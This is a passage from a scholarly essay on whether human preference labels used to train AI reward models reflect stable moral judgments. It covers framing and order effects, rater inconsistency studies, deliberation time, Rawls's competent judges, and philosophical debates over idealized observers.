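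On these dilemmas, about one verdict in seven failed Firth's consistency condition within a week. Some of the changes may be measurement error, since people may choose a number casually in an online survey but judge more steadily when something depends on their answer. Paid raters probably judge more like survey respondents than like people making real decisions.

### From changed verdicts to unreliable ones

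Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on both the meta-analysis and the stability study, has used framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral claims are self-evident. If a person calls an act wrong under one description and permissible under another that reports the same facts, at least one of her verdicts is mistaken. If she can't tell which, she needs a further reason to trust either. She usually sees only one description, so she can't tell which of her verdicts would have changed under another.

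How much damage this does depends partly on how many verdicts change. Suppose a fraction *f* of people would give incompatible verdicts under two descriptions. At most one verdict in each such pair can be right, so the average error rate across the two descriptions is at least

$$\frac{f}{2}$$

If *f* is 0.14, as in the week-long study, at least 7% of verdicts are wrong. The share could be higher, because verdicts that never change can also be wrong.

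Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that *f* for framing is difficult to find when each person sees only one version. Given the philosophers' 79% and 32%, the share who would have changed their choice could be anywhere from 47% to 89%. It would be 47% if everyone who chose the risky program in the "saved" version would also have chosen it in the "die" version, and 89% if the two groups of risky choosers overlapped as little as possible. Researchers can count the changes directly by showing everyone both versions, though people's first answer may influence their second.

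One reply to Sinnott-Armstrong is that most verdicts stay the same. Joanna Demaree-Cotton has defended a version of it, and Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and in small ways. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues dispute May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if the estimates were right. The reply works well for verdicts that hardly anyone would change. But people disagree much more about lies to the dying than about torture for entertainment, so a low average rate of change is weak evidence that verdicts in the nurse's case are stable.

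The disease case is also less damaging than its large numbers make it seem. Both programs save 200 people on average, so someone might reasonably think them equally good and choose between them based on the wording. That person would choose differently in the two versions without making a moral mistake in either. The shift in Switch is harder to excuse this way because people were rating how good or bad an act was, rather than picking one of two options.

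Another reply is that the two descriptions may report different facts, because people might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "600 will die" to mean that at least 600 will. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that, if so, experts who knew the intended meaning should have shown smaller effects, but those experts did not.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood defend order effects by arguing that an earlier case can be legitimate evidence about a later one. Someone who has just judged Push and found it terrible has a reason to ask whether Switch is so different. She may also have been surer about Push than about Switch to begin with, in which case it would be reasonable for Push to change her view of Switch more than Switch changes her view of Push. The ratings show this asymmetry.

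If this is the explanation, people should reach the same view once they have seen both cases, since they then have the same evidence. The 2012 study partly tests this, because participants went on to judge a general principle, the doctrine of double effect. It holds that using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% accepted it after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. This counts against Horne and Livengood's explanation, but the result did not recur in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%. A better test would let people revise both ratings at the end and then check whether the order still made a difference.

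Order effects may be a problem for a developer even if each rater updates her views reasonably. Raters who read different cases before judging the nurse's lie will base their labels on different evidence, and the reward model has no record of which cases each rater had just read.

### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should find out whether labels record preferences at all before deciding how to combine the labels.

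Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. Suppose a rater prefers the answer that condemns a nurse's lie in March and the one that excuses it in April. She may have had no opinion and clicked because the page required it, which is a *non-attitude*. She may have formed a view on the spot, thinking mainly of honesty in March and of comfort in April, which is a *constructed preference*. If she misread an answer or the instructions, her label is a *measurement artifact*. Or she may have a *genuine preference* that has not yet settled. The researchers would discard or discount non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, repair the task or screen raters when there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

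Theories of ideal judges give no reason to object to a view just because the rater formed it on the spot. Smith's spectator, for instance, need not have had an opinion about the case beforehand. A preference constructed on the spot is a problem when it depends on which consideration the wording happened to bring to mind.

### Similar questions in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues studied how common inconsistency is, using two datasets in which the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

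Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts with a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings **u** and **v**:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers required at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair if her two scores differed by 15 points or more. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

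Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often raters contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained identical replies, and a rater may reasonably give different scores to different replies to the same prompt. In an appendix, the researchers count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, so the result depends heavily on which pairs they include. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other.

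The three remaining pairs are a fairer test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

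Even these pairs are open to dispute, because one researcher decided which were equivalent. A rater who knows little about reactors might read the first request as sabotage and the second as engineering. She would be wrong about the facts, and better information might help her more than better wording. In another "equivalent" pair, one question is which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives and the other is where the bank's chief executive went to college. The questions differ, but both are harmless, and only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

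In a pair about looking for security flaws in an app, 22.2% of people rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated the first prompt higher and others the second, so the differences nearly cancelled out. In the reactor pair, 24.2% gave ratings that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Asking more people would not have removed that difference.

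Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a person scored the same reply from the same model more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

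All 18 cases about greetings and other small talk were non-attitudes, but the researchers had used the type of content to help classify the cases, so this result partly follows from their method. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. Careless ratings of greetings are therefore poor evidence that people lack opinions about the nurse. The sample also included only people who had contradicted themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset are non-attitudes.

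### What changed when inconsistent raters were left out

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters affect the majority's verdict on a prompt. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of her ratings chosen at random}}$$

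A ratio well below 1 means that she rated prompts on that theme more alike than prompts in general. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. The paper reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

The appendix gives smaller numbers for the simulation behind this claim. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure is close to the sum of the two. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a majority of five can easily change, so we should expect fewer flips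 in ordinary data.

A larger problem is that the ratio does not count contradictions. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a worried parent's question to a request for methods. One rater scores them 85, 90, 88, 92 and 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 80 and 95. If the two raters' scores on other themes are similarly spread out, the second rater will have the higher ratio, although she may be better at telling the prompts apart. Filtering her out would make the labels stricter and possibly worse.

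Consistent raters saw more harm, but they weren't necessarily right. They may have noticed dangers that others missed, or reacted to the topic and ignored the details. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits hardly predict a rater's inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

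### What task design can remove

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats reveal people who answer at random, but the cutoff for excluding raters shouldn't be strict. In the week-long study, excluding anyone who switched sides once would have removed more than half the participants.

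Order is fairly easy to control. A developer can show each rater the items in a different random order and swap the positions of answers A and B for half the raters, so that position affects no item more than another. However, random order does not recover the verdict people would have given each item on its own. In the 2015 study, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, and mixing the two orders gave 3.7. A developer who wants people's unprompted reactions should use only first judgments, which is expensive because each rater then supplies only one. A cheaper compromise is to separate moral cases with unrelated tasks, though someone would have to test whether that works. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a measure of order consistency but report no results for it in either dataset.

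The form of a question can also change which act people judge more moral, as Landy, Lemli and colleagues report in *Moral preference reversals*, based on six studies with 719 participants. A developer who asks raters to score answers A and B separately may therefore get a different winner from one who asks them to compare the two. An "unsure" button would at least let people with no opinion say so, and separate questions about honesty and kindness could show which of the two a rater had in mind.

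Wording is the hardest factor to control because every question needs some wording. One nurse may ask a chatbot whether it was wrong to deceive a dying man, and another whether it was wrong to spare him the news. The developer can apply the irrelevant-factor test to the two versions. If the labels differ, she can show another group both versions together, but their judgments may still depend on which they read first. In the 2015 study, people who had already answered a question about deaths were more willing to take the risk when the next question described lives saved.

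## Reflection and time to deliberate

A rater might condemn the nurse's lie when the question says "deceive" but excuse it when the question says "spare". If she thought longer, she might settle on one verdict. Partly for this reason, many theorists want moral judges to be reflective. But people use "reflection" for at least four activities, and a rater can do one without the others.

She can take more time. She can hear an argument she hadn't considered, such as the daughter's complaint that her father died without mourning his son. She can make her judgments more consistent, for example after noticing that she condemns the nurse but would excuse a doctor who told the same lie. Or she can inspect her own reaction and decide whether to stand by it. The man who still recoils from dancing, years after deciding that it harms nobody, has inspected his reaction and disowned it.

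Time is the easiest of these conditions to provide, and psychologists have studied it most. It is also the weakest, because a rater given ten extra minutes may not use them to deliberate.

### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls, who later proposed the veil of ignorance, set out conditions for a competent moral judge that actual people could meet. The judge needs normal intelligence, the general knowledge we expect of an average intelligent person, and the facts of the case. She must also be reasonable, which means she follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for her own biases. She must understand the interests in conflict, from experience if possible and otherwise by imagining what they mean to the people who have them.

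Like Firth, Rawls refuses to define a good judge by her verdicts or principles. He wants to test moral principles against her verdicts, which would be circular if she qualified as a judge by accepting those principles. He also excludes race and class as criteria of competence, because neither has any known connection with gaining knowledge.

Rawls does not use everything a competent judge says. He uses only her considered judgments, which have to meet seven more conditions.

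| Rawls's condition | What a developer could check |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding one way rather than the other | Whether her pay or future work depends on her verdict |
| She has nothing to gain personally | Any conflicts of interest she declares |
| The conflict is real, and preferably ordinary and not especially difficult | Whether the request came from a real user |
| She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a chance to state their side | What the case file contains and how long she spent on it |
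| She feels certain | What she says when asked |
| Competent judges reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places | Repeated items and other raters' labels |
| She did not consciously apply ethical principles to reach it | Her instructions and her account of how she decided |

A developer can check most of these conditions at least roughly, because they concern the situation in which someone judges. The judge's own traits are harder to check. Tests exist for intelligence and knowledge, but a rater can easily claim to be open-minded. Rawls admits that his criteria are vague and that we sometimes could not tell whether someone was competent.

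Ordinary rating work seems to fail several of the seven conditions. If a company drops raters who disagree with its staff, raters can lose work by judging honestly. Rawls's last condition excludes verdicts that people derive from a principle, because such verdicts can't be evidence for that principle. A rater who follows a guideline that puts truthfulness before helpfulness may fail this condition, though Rawls does allow common-sense rules such as keeping promises. If raters produced their labels by applying a company's guideline, the company can't use those labels as evidence for the guideline.

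The nurse's lie would probably fail Rawls's test for considered judgments too. He imagines a type of case that a third of competent judges decide one way, a third the other way, and the rest can't decide. None of those verdicts would count as a considered judgment. He wants to start with cases competent people agree on, find principles that would lead to the same verdicts, and then see whether those principles can settle harder cases to nearly everyone's satisfaction. A reward model also extends judgments from some cases to others, but it uses scores, while Rawls requires principles in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand and criticize.

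Once people have such principles, they can use them to correct their judgments. In Rawls's example, someone blames a man for a trait he would have had whatever he chose. She may withdraw the blame when reminded of the rule that nobody deserves blame for such traits. Rawls counts this in the rule's favour, and adds that we would like to find a false belief or bias that explains her earlier judgment. But she could also make her views coherent by keeping the blame and giving up the rule. Rawls chooses between the two by which seems wrong to competent judges on reflection, so the choice still depends on a feeling. If her verdicts depended on the order in which she met the cases, as the philosophers' verdicts on the boxcar did, she could reach a coherent view that depended on that arbitrary order.

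Rawls treats considered judgments as the ones most likely to be correct and compares his method to the way we test rules for weighing scientific evidence. This fits the evidential reading better than the constitutive one.

### What happens when people take longer

Most experiments on deliberation time use dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice the one person "utilitarian", although people may make it without accepting utilitarianism. According to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, a quick emotional reaction makes people refuse, and slower reasoning can override it. If so, people with more time should choose the sacrifice more often.

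Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested this with 67 psychology students in Basel. The students read each dilemma, usually for a little under half a minute. One group then had at most eight seconds to say whether the act was right, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas that involved physically harming someone as a means of saving others, such as throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat, the hurried students rejected the act 52% of the time and the others 31%. The groups showed no reliable difference on the other seven dilemmas.

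In a second experiment, 80 students chose their own pace after being told either to answer intuitively or to deliberate. In the same three dilemmas, the refusal rate was 50% among those told to answer intuitively and 32% among those told to deliberate. The students who deliberated took about 12 seconds on average and the others about 4.5, so "deliberation" here meant very little thinking.

Another result makes these experiments harder to interpret. A separate group of 34 students spent three minutes on a distracting task and then answered intuitively. They refused 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had three minutes to deliberate. Suter and Hertwig suggest that the distracted students may have controlled their first reaction through unconscious thought. Alternatively, hurry itself may have made people refuse, so that any pause would have removed the effect.

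A much larger experiment, reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), did not find the same pattern. 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four dilemmas. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group made the utilitarian choice 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The theory should have fit the footbridge dilemma best, but it fit worst there, as 25% of the hurried group thought it right to push the man, compared with 15% of the delayed group.

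*The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* reports a similar comparison among about 1,500 people. On the longer questions, the hurried group took 21 seconds on average and the delayed group 49, but their moral judgments did not differ reliably. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Depending on the study, researchers set time limits, told participants to think carefully, distracted them or tired them. The average effect was in the direction Greene's theory predicts but not statistically significant, even when Rehren considered only dilemmas about direct physical harm.

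As with framing, comparisons between groups can't show how many people would change their minds. If more thought moved 12% of people towards the sacrifice and 10% away from it, the groups would differ by only 2 percentage points, even though 22% had changed their verdict.

In *The intuitive greater good*, Bago and De Neys used a two-response design, in which they asked each person about the same dilemma twice. People first answered under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little attention for reasoning. They then considered the dilemma again without those pressures and gave a final answer. Most people whose final answer was to sacrifice one person had already given that answer the first time, so they had not needed slow reasoning to overcome an initial refusal.

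A weakness of this design is that people may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, though some do change it. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012), 65 people answered under a time limit and again without one. Where the harm was a side effect, utilitarian choices rose from 48% to 54%. Where the harm involved personal force as a means to an end, the extra time had no reliable effect. This pattern is the reverse of what Suter and Hertwig found. But the result depends on how researchers sort the dilemmas. When Cummins and Cummins sorted theirs by how much conflict they caused, extra time increased utilitarian choices in the high-conflict ones.

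Greene has since changed his view of the role of speed. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he accepts that De Neys has made a compelling case that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks two distinct processes are at work, mainly because of studies of people with brain lesions.

The evidence suggests that a short delay does little to change a group's average verdict on these dilemmas. Perhaps reflection adds little to moral judgment, but these delays don't count as reflection in Rawls's sense, because they were too short and nobody learned a new fact or heard from the people involved. The countdown on the screen also didn't make participants imagine each person's situation in turn, as Smith's spectator would have.

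### Telling people to reason, and giving them an argument

Other researchers have tried to change how people think instead of how long. In a 2012 article, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene gave some participants the Cognitive Reflection Test before a set of moral dilemmas. The test consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and was meant to make people more reflective. Those who took it first made more utilitarian judgments. However, FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records two failed attempts to replicate the result. One of them had 298 participants, compared with 92 in the original analysis.

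Direct instructions may have a larger effect, but not always in the same direction. Simpson (2024) found that telling people to rely on reason made them more utilitarian about sacrificing others and about sacrificing themselves, and a preregistered study repeated the result. Asking people to think about the reasons for their choices seems to have a different effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that it made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for acting over doing nothing.

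People told to "rely on reason" may take this as an instruction to count lives, while people looking for reasons they could state may think of rules such as "don't kill". If so, a rating page that tells raters to "think rationally" might get different labels for the nurse's lie than one that tells them to "explain your choice". Both instructions would encourage reflection, but neither would be neutral between sparing people pain and telling them the truth.

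What people reflect on also matters. In the experiments in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (2019), encouraging intuition made people less willing to harm one person for a greater good, but not less willing to help strangers impartially. We may therefore learn little from sacrificial dilemmas about how reflection affects judgments of a lie meant to comfort someone.

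In Paxton, Ungar and Greene's second experiment, people read about consensual sex between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument made people more accepting, but only if they had time to think about it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students, which anyone relying on this result should also consider.

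The weak argument is useful in the design whatever the size of the effect, because someone who has just read an argument may change her answer to please the researcher or because it was the last thing she read. If a weak argument changes people's answers as much as a strong one, they are probably not responding to the arguments' merits. To test whether the daughter's argument would change raters' minds, a developer could show it to some raters and show others an equally long but irrelevant argument, such as that the nurse had been late for work that day. The developer would still have to decide which argument was the strong one.

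### When a changed verdict is a better one

Greene once argued that utilitarian judgments are more reliable than judgments about rights and duties, partly because he linked the former to controlled reasoning and the latter to emotion. The experiments on time have weakened the psychological part of that argument. Even if they had supported it, a link to controlled reasoning would not by itself show that utilitarian judgments are more reliable. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticizes the assumption that slow, deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

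People can use extra time to find excuses. The nurse might feel at once that she had wronged the dying man, then spend an evening persuading herself that he had not really wanted an answer. Her second verdict would be more deliberate, but we would have good reason to trust the first.

We therefore need another standard for calling a change an improvement. Most people would accept a factual one. If a rater rereads the case and notices that the man had asked his family never to hide bad news from him, her new verdict rests on better information, whatever she decides.

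A developer can also use the irrelevant-factor test to study the effect of giving raters more time. Suppose the developer asks raters to judge a lie, and randomly varies both the wording of the question and the time they have. Among hurried raters, 60% condemn the lie when the question says "deceive" and 40% when it says "spare". Among raters who take ten minutes, the figures are 52% and 48%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 4, so longer thought has made the verdicts less dependent on wording. The developer can conclude this without knowing whether the lie was wrong. Such a result would be encouraging, but more time may not have this effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some of their philosophers to take their time and made them wait before answering, and the order of the cases still affected their verdicts.

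Reflection can also make a verdict better justified without changing it. A rater who looks for objections to her view and finds none persuasive has more reason to hold it than one who never looked. Studies that count only changed answers don't distinguish between these two raters.

### Thirty-five minutes on one request

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, gave people much longer to reflect and a tree of decisions to reflect on. Their system, which they call a conceptual multiverse, divides the answer to a question into these decisions. For a request to a chatbot, the first decision is about what the person is trying to do. A landlord who asks how to remove a tenant without a formal lease may want the lawful procedure, may be planning to force the tenant out, or may just be angry. Later decisions are about who might be harmed, whether to refuse, and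 what to say. Each route through the tree leads to a different answer.

Five graduate students in computer science each chose one request that people are known to disagree about. They first spent about ten minutes ranking four possible answers, much as a rater does, and then wrote down what an ideal answer would be and what it had to get right. Next, they spent about 35 minutes on the tree, marking routes as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Finally, the researchers asked the students whether their views had changed.

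Two of the five changed their ideal answer. One was considering a question about why skin-whitening products are popular in some Asian countries. This person first wanted the chatbot to begin with the harm such products do, but later preferred that it give historical and commercial context and then ask what the user wanted to know. The other was considering a question about whether homosexuality is a sin. This person first wanted the chatbot only to ask which religious tradition the user meant, but later added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer.

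The other three kept their answers but added to them. One student still wanted the chatbot to refuse to help someone cheat in an exam, but now also wanted it to ask why the person was tempted and offer help with studying. Another considered letting the chatbot polish an essay that called European colonization a blessing for indigenous people, in case it was for a class. The student then decided that people would exploit the exception, and again wanted the chatbot to refuse. A preference label would have been the same before and after, although the student had tested the view and now had another reason for it.

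Three of the students ended up more confident and two less. One of the two said, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident". This is a problem for Rawls's requirement that a judge feel certain. A hurried rater may feel certain because she has seen only one side, and she could stop meeting the requirement after reflecting.

Five participants are too few to estimate how often people in general would revise their views. The researchers also looked for students who were likely to have opinions about how AI should behave, and such people may be unusually willing to refine those opinions. No group spent 35 minutes thinking about the request without the tree, so some of the revisions might have come from the extra time or from being asked a second time.

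The tree also guides the reflection, because a student who works through every branch considers many answers to questions that someone else chose. The researchers worked with one alignment specialist on what the decisions should cover, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, then generated and checked them. The researchers built the tree around the tension between giving users what they ask for and preventing harm. Someone who thought the main issue was honesty, or the chatbot's duty to a religious community, might find little about it in the tree.

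Few raters have nearly this much time. OpenAI's screenshot shows less than six minutes on the clock at the third page, which suggests about two minutes a page, though this is weak evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget allows 50 cents a label, which also pays for two minutes at $15 an hour. At that wage, 35 minutes costs $8.75, so 10,000 labels would cost $87,500 instead of $5,000, not counting the cost of preparing the trees.

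A developer could instead reserve the long sessions for a few hundred requests on which quick raters disagree. These sessions would also produce reasons along with labels. The student who returned to refusing, for example, left a reason that a developer could examine and another rater could dispute. To find out whether the tree was worth using, the developer could give a second group the same requests and 35 minutes with only a blank page, then compare the objections each group considered.

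## What gives idealized responses their authority

A rater who has the relevant facts, no stake in the case and 35 minutes to think seems a better judge of the nurse's lie than one who answers after ten seconds. If the lie is wrong whatever anyone feels about it, this is easy to explain, because good conditions help the rater notice that it is wrong. On the constitutive reading, however, suitable judges' reactions make the lie wrong, so there is no prior wrong for them to notice. Anyone who holds that reading needs another reason to prefer some conditions to others.

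### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, doubts that most of these theorists have such a reason. He compares judges to watches. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time, and a watch with a weak battery may show the wrong one. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery would be no reason to distrust it.

Applied to wrongness, his argument runs as follows:

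1. On the constitutive reading, certain responses make acts wrong. They do not detect a wrongness that was already there.
2. The ideas that attract people to this reading, such as that values must connect with what we care about, favour people's actual responses.
3. Actual responses often lead to implausible verdicts, so theorists turn to idealized ones.
4. They need some reason for this besides the better verdicts, because a theorist could rig many different theories to give the same verdicts.
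5. The natural reason for improving the conditions of a response is to make it a more reliable detector of an independent fact.
6. Step 1 prevents these theorists from giving that reason.
7. Unless they have another, their idealization is ad hoc.

Enoch considers whether our ordinary ways of justifying claims about value could supply the missing reason. If someone praises lifelong solitude and turns out to have no idea what it is like, we stop treating her as a competent judge. Enoch accepts this, but thinks we do it because we implicitly believe in independent facts about value, which informed people detect better. He allows that this belief may be false, so a theorist could propose a revised idea of value that does without such facts. Enoch concedes that his argument is weaker against this kind of theory. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that many leading defenders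 of idealization, including Lewis and Brandt, offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

### Responding to the thing itself

Sobel also gives a reason for idealizing that Enoch had not considered, though he defends it only for theories of a person's own good. Suppose researchers want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. They have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do all this without knowing which flavour she will prefer. These precautions help her detect an independent fact about how each flavour tastes to her, not about which is best. Similarly, someone who knows what a marriage would be like can want or reject that marriage, instead of one she falsely imagines.

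Sobel also rejects step 2. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't regard the desires she forms from their answers as alien to her. But she may wish she didn't have some of her actual desires.

His defence works only if idealization can give people an accurate idea of their options, and he doubted that it could in his earlier attack on full-information theories.

In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen sees no prospect of extending Sobel's reply to moral value. This seems right about impartiality but too strong about information. If the colleague excuses the lie because she wrongly thinks the father wanted comfort, she is excusing something other than what the nurse did. The daughter may picture the lie accurately and still condemn it more harshly because the man was her father, and more information would not correct that. Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization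 in theories of a person's good have both overlooked how different its roles can be. In moral theories too, a good defence of one condition may not support another.

### Conditions that grow out of practice

Kauppinen defends impartiality by pointing to the trouble people get into without it. If everyone on the ward judged lies according to whom they liked, staff and families would quarrel constantly. People want to avoid this, so they learn to discount some reactions and defer to others. Kauppinen considers a point of view ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids the practical problems that uncorrected reactions cause. Moral judgment deals with conflict between people. Bad taste and imprudence cause other problems, such as garish wallpaper and ill health, which call for other kinds of judge.

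This reason to idealize does not assume independent moral facts. But people can also keep the peace by ignoring someone who can't complain, and the dying father will never quarrel with anyone about the lie. Kauppinen partly guards against this by asking for a solution that doesn't depend on luck and that helps people get what they want, whatever that is, and the father wanted the truth. However, Kauppinen has in mind people who interact with one another, and a community could disagree about who belongs among them.

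Ben-Moshe also starts from practice. People who find their actual judges ignorant or biased learn to imagine a better one, and this doesn't assume an independent moral fact. More controversially, he thinks that because people's approval and disapproval constitute our first assessment of conduct, we may assume that the better judge's approval and disapproval constitute right and wrong.

A practice can begin with people's responses and still be about something other than those responses. People judged fevers by touch long before they had thermometers, and could learn not to trust a hand that had just been in cold water. That doesn't mean a fever consists in how a forehead feels. Ben-Moshe thinks our moral practices commit us to the claims that what is right doesn't depend on what any person or group happens to approve of, and that we might all be wrong. His theory allows for both. Enoch thinks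 our practices also commit us to independent moral facts.

Ben-Moshe therefore has a good answer to the charge that the conditions are ad hoc. But he doesn't have a strong argument for the constitutive reading, because someone who thinks good judges only detect wrongness could accept everything he says about why we want them informed and impartial.

### Who certifies the standard

We can also ask what makes Smith's impartial spectator the right judge. The spectator is bound to approve of his own reactions, because on Smith's account approving of a feeling means finding that you share it, and he shares all his own feelings. If we ask a different judge, we need to explain why she doesn't set the moral standard instead and who judged her reactions to be good, which starts a regress.

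Sayre-McCord suggests instead asking the spectator whether he approves of our using his reactions as our standard. Ben-Moshe replies that the spectator would have no conceivable reason to disapprove, but he might have one. Smith thought self-love makes it hard to see things as others do, so people who try to consult the spectator may often imagine someone who agrees with them. A spectator who knew this might prefer them to follow simple rules. Ben-Moshe could answer that this is an objection to a way of making decisions, not to the standard itself.

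His own solution is to ask whether we, as actual people, could recognize the spectator as the best version of our own moral selves, which he calls a standard of accessibility. He thinks most people could, because they can learn facts, sympathize and use their imagination, and because they want to deserve approval.

Someone can then ask what justifies relying on accessibility. Ben-Moshe replies that accessibility only has to reassure us that the spectator is a suitable standard, and doesn't determine which acts are wrong. He also borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through any higher-order desires she might have. Ben-Moshe's main reply is that we either could not understand a standard beyond our ideal selves or would not care about it.

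These replies explain why people might stop asking for further standards, but they don't show that people stop in the right place. A cult member may identify decisively with the leader's view of right and wrong. Too many judges are also accessible. A slaveholder could see his best self in a spectator who is fair to other slaveholders, probably more easily than in one who is also fair to slaves. Ben-Moshe argues that the slaveholder's wish to deserve approval could lead him, by reasoning, to the spectator who is also fair to slaves. Even if it could, both spectators would be accessible to him, so accessibility alone gives him no reason to prefer the fairer one.

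The evidential reading has a regress too. Someone who says that informed and impartial people detect wrongness more reliably has to explain how she knows, and she has no independent measure of wrongness to check their judgments against. At best she can test judges on cases that hardly anyone disputes, such as torture for entertainment, and hope that those who do well are also reliable on disputed ones, such as lying to the dying.

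The essay *On the limits of idealized values* raises a more general doubt about whether you should value what an idealized version of you would value. Its author had leaned towards that view, but now doubts that it provides a "privileged and authoritative" standard, at least without strong empirical assumptions. A developer could share that doubt and still prefer informed raters for Sobel's reason, or impartial ones for Kauppinen's, since neither reason requires her to show that the raters' verdicts are final.

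### When a better-placed rater gives a worse answer

Real raters will usually meet only some of the conditions, and meeting one more doesn't necessarily bring their verdicts closer to the ideal one.

Suppose ideal judges would all rate the harm of the nurse's lie at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. A rater doesn't know that the father always wanted the truth, and her ignorance lowers her rating by 20. Her own mother died in the same hospital, and her anger with the staff raises it by 20. The two errors cancel, so she answers 60.

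| What the developer corrects | Her rating | Distance from the ideal verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 0 |
| Only her ignorance | 80 | 20 |
| Only her partiality | 40 | 20 |
| Both | 60 | 0 |

If the developer tells her about the father's wishes and does nothing about her anger, she becomes better informed and ends up 20 points out. In general, let *D* be her total error and *d* the part that the developer removes. Removing it helps only if

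$$|D - d| < |D|$$

This holds when *d* has the same sign as *D* and is less than twice as large. It fails, for example, if partiality adds 20 points and ignorance subtracts 15. She starts 5 points too high, and removing the partiality leaves her 15 points too low.

The calculation assumes that the two effects simply add together. But an angry rater might give extra weight to the news about the father's wishes, so that learning it would raise her rating by more than 20.

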